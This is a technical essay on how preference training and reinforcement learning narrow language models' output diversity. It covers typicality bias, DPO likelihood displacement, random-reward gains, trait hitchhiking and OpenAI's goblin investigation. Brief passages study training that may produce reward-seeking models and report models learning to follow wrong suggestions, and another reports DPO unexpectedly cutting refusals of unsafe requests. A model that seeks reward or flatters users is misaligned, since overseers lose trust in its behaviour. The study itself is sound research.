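Suppose the reference model that picks 7 with probability 15% picks each of the other ten numbers with probability 8.5%, so 7 is 1.76 times as likely as any other number. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 5, and training raises this ratio to 1.76⁵, or about 17. The new probability of 7 is then 17/(17 + 10), or about 63%. This happens even though the reward has no term for 7, and the graders may never have seen a response to a request for a random number.

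The flat-reward test predicts no change if every answer has the same reward. But graders who think all eleven numbers are equally good can still produce an unequal reward if familiarity influences their judgments.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the answer that was more probable under a base model received the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5 Base. If two answers differ by 0.5 in average log-probability per token, an α of 0.57 means that graders choose the more probable one about 57% of the time.

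For most answers, these estimates can't be put directly into the exponent, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the estimates use the average per token. The two are the same for a one-token answer, where α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 give an exponent of 6.7. However, HelpSteer contains ordinary assistant replies, so it isn't evidence that 0.57 applies to a reply consisting of a single number. For an answer of 100 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is only 0.0057 on the total, and the exponent is 1.06. That can still matter, because the log-probabilities of two long answers may differ by 50 or more, and at a difference of 50 this exponent would multiply the odds between them by about 17.

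One of two equally correct answers may be more helpful because it is clearer or better organized, and a base model may also assign it a higher probability. Part of α could therefore be a reasonable preference for good writing. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that five base models agreed with the recorded preferences more than half the time in four datasets, but the preferred answers may also have been better written.

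The formula also uses a single reference model for both typicality and the KL penalty. Typicality comes from a base model, but the KL penalty is usually measured against the SFT model. If the two models assign the highest probability to different numbers, the optimum combines their distributions, and its most likely number may not be the base model's.

Typicality bias in preference data can't be the only cause of narrowing, because narrowing also occurs without preference optimization. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave models a target distribution, asked for one sample at a time and measured the total variation distance between the target and the samples, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. A model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B has a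 distance of 0.30.

Averaged over five targets, the distance rose from 0.20 for the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 0.45 for the instruction-tuned version, whose public description mentions SFT but no RLHF. It rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. In OLMo 2, the distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Typicality bias could account for much of the increase at DPO, but the increase at SFT was almost as large.

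Jang and colleagues also moved OLMo 2's weights gradually from the base model to the SFT model. The distance rose from 0.236 to 0.317, and reached 0.410 when they went 25% beyond the SFT model in the same direction. The prompt format can't explain this rise because they kept the prompt fixed. Further training isn't enough to cause the problem, since Qwen2.5-Coder, which was pretrained further on text without instructions, did slightly better than the original base model.

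### Distinguishing sharpening from a specific reward

Typicality bias sharpens every distribution, but a reward model might also have learned to like 7 in particular. To tell these apart, take the formula for the optimum and compare any two answers a and b:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\gamma\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}+\frac{r_{\text{true}}(a)-r_{\text{true}}(b)}{\beta}.$$

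An investigator can plot the tuned model's log-odds against the reference model's for pairs of answers from many prompts. If training only sharpened the distributions, the points should lie on a straight line through the origin with slope γ, and the same γ should fit coin flips, letters and dog names as well as numbers. A reward for a particular answer would move the pairs that include it off the line. The answers should have similar lengths, because α may depend on length.

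This test requires the reference model to pick some of the numbers other than 7 more often than others. If it picks them all equally often, a reward for 7 can produce exactly the same distribution as sharpening. Suppose it picks 7 with probability 15%, 3 with 12%, 0 with 4% and the remaining eight numbers equally often. The table compares sharpening with an exponent of 5 to a reward for 7 alone, chosen to give 7 the same final probability.

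| Number | Reference model | After sharpening | After a reward for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15% | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| 3 | 12% | 17.9% | 6.4% |
| Each of the other eight | 8.6% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| 0 | 4% | 0.07% | 2.1% |

Sharpening makes 3 more likely and nearly eliminates 0. The reward for 7 lowers both by the same factor.

Removing the favourite number and rescaling the rest can help distinguish sharpening from a specific reward. In the same example, removing 7 leaves 3 with a probability of 39% after sharpening, compared with 14% after the specific reward. Jang and colleagues did something similar by telling GPT-4o not to pick 42, its favourite number between 1 and 100. It then picked 37 in 52% of calls. A reward for 42 alone would not have this effect, but rewards for several numbers might. Mentioning 42 also changes the prompt, which could be avoided by reading the probabilities under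 the original prompt and then removing 42.

Something similar happens with character names in stories. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* and found that banning the overused names led the models to overuse new ones. Sharpening would produce this pattern, but so could repeated names in the training data.

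Rank order provides another check on sharpening, because raising probabilities to a positive power never changes which of two answers is more likely. Llama 3.1's top choice is consistent with sharpening, since it was 7 both before and after tuning, but the order of the other ten numbers would be more informative. In the text-davinci-002 case, the top choice changed from 42 to 97, which sharpening alone can't explain, at least if the base model was a fair stand-in for the real starting point.

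Temperature gives a more demanding test. For single-token answers, sampling the base model at temperature 1/γ should reproduce the tuned model, and sampling the tuned model at temperature γ should reproduce the base model. This doesn't hold exactly for longer answers, because temperature acts on each token separately. Suppose a model begins with A or B equally often, always finishes A the same way, and finishes B in ten equally likely ways. If γ is 2, squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives the A answer 91% of the total. Sampling tokens at temperature 0.5 leaves it at 50%, because the model still begins with A and B equally often.

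West and Potts ran a version of this test on the 8B models. They raised each tuned model's temperature until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. If tuning had only sharpened the base model's distribution, the tuned model's numbers should have been at least as evenly spread as the base model's. They were less evenly spread in every case, because much of the added entropy came from tokens that weren't valid numbers.

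This is evidence against pure sharpening, but it isn't conclusive, because the base and tuned models had different prompt formats and the first token of a reply need not be the number. A better test would use the same format for both models, restrict the probabilities to the eleven numbers, and then look for a temperature that makes the two distributions match.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

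Models that have lost randomness in their answers may still have the concept of a random choice. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the model responded to the stated percentages, but only by choosing the likelier option.

Across five such tasks, eight prompts that asked for one sample per call had average distances of 0.43 to 0.52 from the target. These included prompts that warned the model about its bias and prompts that walked it through a sampling algorithm. The algorithm didn't help because it required a random number, and the model's choice of that number was biased. Two other prompts asked for the whole distribution in a single reply, either as a list of examples or as a set of probabilities. Both had an average distance of 0.03.

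Stating the probabilities is easy here because the model can copy them from the prompt. Surveys are a harder test. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 opinion questions from American surveys with known results. Its answers were an average distance of 0.46 from the real results when it answered as 100 different people, and 0.22 when it was asked once for the distribution of answers. In a smaller set of trials repeated 50 times, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer every time. The model evidently had information about public opinion that its individual answers did not reflect, though a distance of 0.22 is still a substantial error.

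Sharpening would produce this gap between describing and sampling. A correct description of a 70/30 split is a single text, so a model can give the same correct answer every time. Correct sampling requires the model to give A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. A language model computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same prompt, apart from small numerical differences, so the randomness comes from sampling. Once training has pushed the probability of A close to 1, sampling almost always returns A. For some of GPT-4o's choices, restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but users can set it no higher than 2.

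Randomness can also come from outside the model. When Jang and colleagues varied the wording of the survey questions and the order of the options between calls, the distance from the real results fell by 21%.

Verbalized sampling instead asks the model to describe a distribution of replies, for example by requesting five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues report that creative writing produced this way is 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as writing requested one piece at a time, and that the method recovers about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. They argue that the most likely reply to a request for one joke is a stereotypical joke, whereas the most likely reply to a request for a distribution contains several different jokes.

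Much of the benefit of requesting a list of answers with probabilities seems to come from asking for several answers at once. On jokes, the average diversity score was 30.0 for single requests, 58.8 for a plain list and 62.5 for a list with probabilities. For poems, the scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that adding probabilities had little advantage over asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, adding probabilities raised coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o. Mozo Quesada and colleagues reduced repetition of character names by 89% by having models write stories with placeholders and then propose sets of names with probabilities.

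A model that describes public opinion well may still be a poor stand-in for individual people. As with calibration, training can change which answer a model gives without removing its information about the alternatives, so a model that keeps answering 42 when asked for a random number may still represent the other numbers as equally good answers. The repeated 42 is therefore weak evidence that the model has a goal involving that number.

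## Separating the effects of the reward from those of the optimizer

Typicality bias, which acts through the reward, can't fully explain narrowing, because some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the less probable of two numbers that earned the same reward. The optimizer, the algorithm that turns rewards into changes in the model's parameters, must have had effects of its own.

### Implicit regularization

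When many solutions satisfy an objective equally well, the training procedure determines which one the model reaches. Implicit regularization is a bias toward some of these solutions that comes from the procedure rather than the objective.

An example with two parameters shows how the optimizer can affect which solution training finds. Suppose the loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Every point on a line has zero loss, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent from (0, 0) can move only along that direction, and it stops at (1, 2). This solution has the smallest sum of squares of all the solutions (5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0)), even though the loss does not favour small parameters.

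With more equations and parameters, written as Xw = y with independent rows in X, gradient descent from w₀ converges to

$$w_\infty=w_0+X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}(y-Xw_0),$$

which is the solution closest to the starting point. In the small example, starting from (4, 0) leads to (4.2, 0.4). A different optimizer can lead somewhere else from the same start. One that uses only the sign of each gradient moves both parameters equally, and from (0, 0) it reaches (1.67, 1.67). Someone who saw the solution (1, 2) and concluded that the developers wanted w₂ to be twice w₁ would be wrong.

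Language models show regularities of this kind too. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the gain in reasoning from reinforcement learning lies in a rank-1 part of the weight change, a matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row. The pattern held across 13 models and 10 algorithms, though none of the rewards specified it. A useful test would be to keep only the rank-1 part and check whether side effects such as overconfidence remain.

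### Staying close to the starting model

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has just written, also tends towards the solution to a new task with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, even without a KL penalty.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Any mixture of A and B would earn full reward. The mixture closest to the starting model is 75% A and 25% B, which is the original distribution with the wrong answers removed. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.22, compared with 0.51 for always using A and 1.61 for always using B. The proof in *RL's Razor* treats each round of RL training as discarding the wrong answers and refitting the model to the rest, which leads to the closest fully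 correct distribution that the model can represent. SFT has no such tendency, and moves the model to B if all the examples use B.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty damaged a model's earlier abilities less than SFT did at similar performance on the new task. The divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted the damage for both methods. It accounted for 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. They also compared algorithms that did and did not learn from wrong answers, and found that training on the model's own fresh answers kept the divergence small in both cases.

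These tasks had checkable answers. The argument should partly carry over to PPO with a reward model, which also trains the model on answers it has just generated, but it gives no reason to expect the same of DPO on a fixed set of comparisons.

### Why common answers gain on equally good ones

*RL's Razor* predicts that A stays three times as common as B. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* follows the gradient step by step and gets a different result. It assumes a model with one adjustable score, or logit, per outcome, which the softmax function turns into probabilities p. Without a KL penalty, the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

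$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,\qquad a_i=r_i-\sum_k p_k r_k.$$

Here a is the advantage, the amount by which an outcome's reward exceeds the model's current average. A and B are both correct, so they have the same advantage. But each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability, so A's logit rises three times as fast as B's. Solving these equations for the example gives the following table.

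| Accuracy | Method A | Method B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (start) | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| 90% | 72% | 18% | 3.9 |
| 99% | 90% | 9% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 3% | 31 |

A and B receive the same reward throughout. The paper attributes the result to the expected-reward objective, but the optimizer also matters. If each logit moved in proportion to its advantage, without the extra factor of p, the ratio would stay at 3, as *RL's Razor* predicts. Real models share parameters across answers and prompts, so neither calculation describes them exactly.

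The paper's further claims that collapse is inevitable and that the ratio grows exponentially are too strong when the good outcomes have equal rewards. The advantage of a correct answer is one minus the accuracy, so the growth slows as the model improves, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes several times as long as reaching 99%. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the equation predicts no change.

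Dividing each outcome's reward by how often it occurs removes the bias towards common outcomes. The paper tests this on a grid with several equally good regions. In two dimensions, GRPO concentrated on one region, while the corrected version covered them all and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

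Chance can narrow a model even when the average update is zero. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, study a simple policy gradient that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. Once the model is always right, every sampled answer k changes the logits f by

$$f\leftarrow f+\eta\,(e_k-q),$$

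where η is the step size, q is the current distribution and e_k is a vector with a 1 for answer k and 0 elsewhere. Averaged over the samples, this change is zero, since answer k comes up with probability q_k. But the KL divergence from an even spread to the model is a convex function of the logits, so random movements increase it on average. Wang and colleagues prove that it never decreases in expectation.

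For example, if two correct answers each have a probability of 50% and the step size is large, at 1, the answer the model samples first rises to 73% and becomes more likely to be sampled again. The direction is random, so this kind of drift could lead some runs to settle on the answer that was initially less likely.

Wang and colleagues saw the narrowing in a one-layer transformer trained to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of different correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model produced only one per pair. Further training then lowered its accuracy on new pairs.

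GRPO should not drift in this way after reaching perfect accuracy. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average, so a group with equal rewards produces no update. In preference training, exact ties are rare because a reward model gives almost every answer a different score. Narrowing may then come from these score differences, from drift, or from both, which makes the optimizer's effect harder to isolate.

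### How DPO can raise answers that nobody compared

DPO does not sample answers during training. Razin and colleagues showed in 2024 that the probability of the preferred answer often falls during DPO, an effect they call likelihood displacement. The DPO loss depends on how the probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one. If both fall but the rejected one falls further, the loss still decreases, and the lost probability goes to other answers.

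The mechanism is easiest to follow for answers of one token. The model computes a hidden vector h from the prompt, and each token v has a vector W_v whose dot product with h is its logit. Let + mark the preferred token and − the rejected one. A small DPO step changes the log-probability of the preferred token in proportion to

$$\|h\|^2\,(1-\pi_{+}+\pi_{-})+\Big(W_{+}-\sum_v \pi_v W_v\Big)\cdot(W_{+}-W_{-}).$$

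The term with ‖h‖² is never negative and comes from adjusting the two tokens' vectors. The other term comes from moving h towards W₊ − W₋, which also changes the logits of every other token. If some of those tokens' vectors point more strongly in that direction than the preferred token's does, the preferred token can lose probability.

Razin and colleagues give the example of training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", which can make "Yes" much more likely. To see how, suppose each vector is a single number: −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and 3 for "Yes", with h = −0.2. Moving h towards W₊ − W₋ means moving it up by a multiple of −2 − (−3) = 1, which helps "Yes" most. One step of size 0.1 has this effect:

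| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 38.6% | 37.0% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 47.2% | 40.7% |
| "Yes" (not in the comparison) | 14.2% | 22.4% |

The probability of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", so the loss has fallen. But the implicit reward is now highest for "Yes", although the grader never saw it. Anyone who inferred the grader's preferences from the changes in probability would conclude that the grader liked "Yes" best.

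This can undo the purpose of training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In many of the comparisons, both answers were refusals, so lowering the probability of the rejected one also made refusals in general less likely. Leaving out the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations reduced the problem. This evidence comes directly from preference training, so we don't need to extrapolate from training on checkable answers.

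### Gains from random rewards

A random reward best isolates the optimizer's effects because it contains no information about the answers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and replaced the correctness check with poor substitutes. The table gives the gain in accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
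|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| A particular answer format | 13.8 |
| Random | 21.4 |

The random reward produced about three-quarters of the gain from the real one. Training also increased the share of answers in which the model reasoned by writing code (which it could not run) from 65% to more than 90%, even with uninformative rewards. An investigator who saw only the models from before and after the random-reward run might infer that the developers had rewarded correct answers or the use of code, though they had rewarded neither.

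The gains mostly did not occur in Llama or OLMo models, so they seem to depend heavily on what the Qwen model already did before training. The Qwen model was more accurate when it wrote code, and training that made its usual behaviors more frequent could therefore also make it more accurate.

It is less obvious why a random reward should strengthen any habit. If the reward is independent of the answer, upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a feature that GRPO shares with PPO. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. The algorithm maximizes

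$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where A is the answer's advantage and ε is usually about 0.2. When A is positive, the upward push on a token stops once ρ passes 1.2. When A is negative, the downward push continues at that point. With random rewards, a token that has risen past the limit therefore tends to come back down.

Clipping limits increases in the probability of rare tokens but not common ones. A token with probability 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, while a token with probability 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible. Clipping therefore favours what the model already does. When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement.

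Later work has questioned how to interpret the accuracy gains. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, also from 2025, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, but for none in a newer set. It had probably seen the MATH-500 questions in pretraining, so random rewards may have helped it recall answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Wu and colleagues found that accurate rewards consistently improved performance and random ones did not. The prompt format may also account for some of the gain, since Liu and colleagues found that the wrong template can hide most of this model's ability.

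These objections weaken the claim that random rewards teach reasoning. They don't weaken the point about inference, because recalling memorized answers and recovering from a bad prompt are also changes that the reward did not favor. *Exploration v.s. Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2025) reports that clipping under random rewards lowers entropy, but that lower entropy alone does not improve accuracy. The loss of entropy is more relevant here because PPO for RLHF uses the same clipping, which could therefore cause some of the narrowing after preference training. Replacing a reward model's scores with coin flips, then measuring the model's calibration and the randomness of the numbers it generates, would test this directly.

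### Traits that spread because they accompany a high reward

Some side effects lie between the reward and the optimizer. A reward may have no term for a trait but still increase it, because answers with the trait tend to score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait s that depends only on the prompt and answer,

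$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s),\qquad \omega=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If half of a model's answers contain a hedge, and an update multiplies the probability of hedged answers by 0.9 on average and of unhedged answers by 1.1, the covariance between hedging and the multiplier is −0.05. The share of hedged answers therefore falls from 50% to 45%.

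Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer from another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%, and then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so a weak model gains by following a suggestion that is right 50% of the time. The covariance, estimated from each model's own samples, closely tracked the measured change.

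The Price equation holds whatever caused the probabilities to change, including drift, so a good match doesn't show that the reward was responsible. The covariance between the reward r and the trait s in the reference model's answers is more useful for testing that. The formula for the regularized optimum implies that a weak reward changes the trait by approximately Cov(r, s)/β. In the earlier example, where replies with explanations scored higher and contained more 7s, this approximation gives a rise of 7.5 percentage points in 7s, compared with an exact rise of 9. An investigator can calculate it before any training. If the covariance is close to zero but the trait changes a lot, the reward on those prompts is an unlikely cause, at least when it is weak relative to β.

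*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) aims to identify the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses these pressures as measurable quantities, so researchers can test competing explanations for why a trait spreads.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes a model more likely to reason about how to earn reward. Some tricks work only in one environment, but working out what the grader rewards can help in many. If training has 10,000 updates and one environment, all of them can reinforce a trick specific to that environment. With 100 environments, only about 100 updates reinforce each specific trick, while all 10,000 can still reinforce the general strategy if learning carries over fully between environments. In the toy model, adding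 more environments can compensate for the strategy being rarer at the start.

That result depends on the general strategy earning more reward on average and transferring at least as well as the specific tricks. The toy model also assumes that practising either doesn't improve the other, which its author calls probably unrealistic. A commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments, so a strategy that spreads under varied training isn't necessarily reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested Olmo 3 directly and could not reproduce an increase in reward-seeking reported for another model.

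The same reasoning might apply to ordinary side effects of preference training. Preference data cover many kinds of requests. If a confident tone slightly raises scores on all of them, every part of the data would reinforce it, whereas only the recipe requests would reinforce a good habit for writing recipes.

### Controls for the reward and the optimizer

The most direct control is to break the link between reward and answer, for example by shuffling the reward model's scores among the answers to each prompt. This keeps the same set of scores but makes them uninformative. If a side effect is as large with shuffled scores as with real ones, the content of the reward can't explain it. A constant reward reveals drift in a simple policy gradient but is less useful with GRPO, where equal scores give no update.

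For DPO, the equivalent control swaps the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. With many labels for each pair, the loss would be lowest at the reference model. With only one label per pair, the model can still fit the random labels, so this control measures the combined effect of overfitting and likelihood displacement.

Another control is to keep the reward fixed and change the algorithm. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compared GRPO with self-distillation, which trains a model to match the probabilities it would give with a correct answer in its prompt. Both methods used the same correctness check. In a toy task with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO covered both regions at every positive β, while self-distillation always collapsed to the one the base model slightly favoured.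 On science questions, self-distillation did well with one attempt, but extra attempts solved few additional problems.

This shows that a reward alone doesn't determine how varied a model will be, but it doesn't isolate the optimizer, because self-distillation has a different optimum from GRPO. If the base model makes one correct answer k times as probable as another, the optimum for a fixed teacher multiplies k by e^{Δ/(1+β)}, where Δ is how much more the sampled demonstrations favour the first answer. With k = 2 and Δ = log 3, the ratio rises to 6 at β = 0 and 3.5 at β = 1, while GRPO's ideal optimum leaves it at 2. Wang and colleagues' comparison of policy gradients with Q-learning, another family of algorithms, has a similar problem. Q-learning kept its variety with rewards for individual steps, but its accuracy was close to zero with only the final reward.

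Varying β can separate the two influences more precisely. At the regularized optimum, the change in the log-odds between two answers is their reward gap divided by β. Suppose the log-odds of 7 over another number rise by 2.5 at β = 0.1 and by 4.5 at β = 0.05. Plotted against 1/β, the line through these points has a slope of 0.2 and an intercept of 0.5. The slope estimates the reward gap. The intercept is the change that would remain under an infinitely strong penalty, so it can't come from the objective. Checking that the relationship is linear takes at least three values of β.

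Existing sweeps of the penalty's strength have given conflicting results. In Wang and colleagues' path-finding task, a stronger penalty preserved more variety and lowered training accuracy, as the formula predicts, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' summarization experiments it reduced variety. Summarization is closer to ordinary preference training, so the path-finding result, which came from a one-layer model and a task with checkable answers, may not carry over.

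The length of training also matters. If a property keeps changing after the reward has levelled off, the reward is a less likely cause. Wang and colleagues' model lost most of its variety after that point. Stopping early, however, can hide a later drop in accuracy. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models on checkable answers with five recipes, two of which penalised divergence from the reference model. In all five, accuracy rose for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

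Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of alternative strategies, and the reward may be partly responsible for that loss. If a model can't tell which of its attempts will succeed, a method that works 80% of the time earns 0.1 more on average than one that works 70% of the time. At β = 0.01, that gap multiplies the odds of the better method by about 22,000 at the optimum. A longer run would then move the model closer to that optimum, whereas drift would not systematically favour the better method. Repeating the run with several seeds can distinguish the two causes, because the model should settle on the same method each time if the reward is responsible, but sometimes on another if drift is.

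## Tracing a side effect to the reward or data that caused it

Shuffling a reward model's scores can show whether the content of the reward matters. But a model's training may combine many rewards and datasets, so explaining a particular habit requires finding which of them caused it. OpenAI has published a detailed example involving goblins.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into its models' frequent use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often.

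Staff then noticed that the goblin mentions clustered in responses using ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an option users could choose. These responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so the rate per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere. If the model had picked up a broad internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

The Nerdy personality came with instructions to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness, which could have produced some mentions of goblins without any special training. But mentions had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy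 personality stood out. It tended to score answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks, but the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which this reward was supposed to favour. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again would test whether the reward favoured the word itself. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was, though even a small advantage can be enough to produce the side effect when β is low.

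Someone with access only to the released models could have found the rise in goblin mentions and, by trying each personality, the link to Nerdy. Those observations fit several explanations, including the playful instructions, graders who liked whimsical metaphors, and training examples full of goblins. Identifying the Nerdy reward as the cause required the training answers and their scores. OpenAI had both, but its account doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured goblins.

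### How the goblins spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions. But when OpenAI tracked the mentions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions.

A simple form of spillover between prompts would produce this pattern. If training adds the same constant to the logit for "goblin" on every prompt, the word's probability grows by about the same factor everywhere, as long as it stays rare. In a hypothetical example, a tripling would take goblins from 1 in 100 Nerdy answers to 3 in 100, and from 1 in 10,000 other answers to 3 in 10,000.

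Reusing a model's outputs as training data can spread a habit. Developers often turn answers from reinforcement learning into examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If some of those answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them before its own reinforcement learning begins, and may then produce more such examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

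Because of this loop, a side effect can outlast the reward that started it, so auditing only the latest model's rewards might not reveal the cause.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less once the personality was gone, but this shows only that the personality's instructions had been eliciting the mentions. Changing the reward and the data together was a sensible fix, but it can't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would take two training runs that differ only in the reward.

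### A reward for happy stories

In an earlier OpenAI experiment, researchers knew the reward from the start. They trained a GPT model to write text that a sentiment model would rate as positive, and accidentally trained it too far. Its stories ended up at a wedding party no matter how they began. The plot usually led there in a reasonable way, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the 2022 post, mistook text-davinci-002 for an RLHF model. Its correction still lists the weddings as an effect of RLHF.

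The model was rewarded for positive sentiment, though the stories alone might suggest that graders liked weddings or that the model had acquired a goal involving them. The sentiment model probably gave weddings higher scores than other happy events, which would make a wedding the highest-scoring ending for almost any story. One could test this by scoring the same story with a wedding, a birthday and a family reunion.

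Knowing what a reward is for therefore isn't enough to predict its side effects, which depend on how it scores particular answers. Few people would have guessed that rewarding "positive sentiment" would lead to weddings, or that rewarding "nerdy" answers would lead to goblins.

### Habits copied from example answers

A model can also pick up an odd habit from SFT, without any reward. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) traced several habits of Tülu 3 to its SFT data. The paper's tool, TURF, uses a language model to describe the features of every prompt and response in the data. Given a strange response, it finds the 1,000 most similar response features and counts which prompt features accompany them. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes answers with unwanted code when a question uses formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, 85% of them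 in a single coding dataset.

A match like this is only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models on altered data. Tülu 3 denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked for the date. Its training data include about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, paired with answers that correctly reject the premise. Models denied true facts less often if they were trained on fewer of these examples, or if they were also trained on questions about real inventions with ordinary answers. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

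Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that follows such problems in more than 100,000 of its training examples. In a second experiment, Murray and colleagues deleted the phrase from the SFT data, and the models trained on the edited data never used it.

Later training generally didn't remove these habits. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, in no pattern that Murray and colleagues could predict. A habit can persist through reinforcement learning even when the reward should discourage it. For example, one mathematics dataset paired problems written in LaTeX, a notation for formulas, with solutions that used a Python library. Tülu 3 can't run the library and sometimes makes up its output. Adding LaTeX to other problems made the model use the library 50% more often and lowered its accuracy, even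 after reinforcement learning on mathematics with checkable answers.

The retraining experiments show that SFT examples can cause a habit. They did not include a full reinforcement-learning pipeline, so they don't show how strong the habit would be after every later stage.

### Elias in the lighthouse

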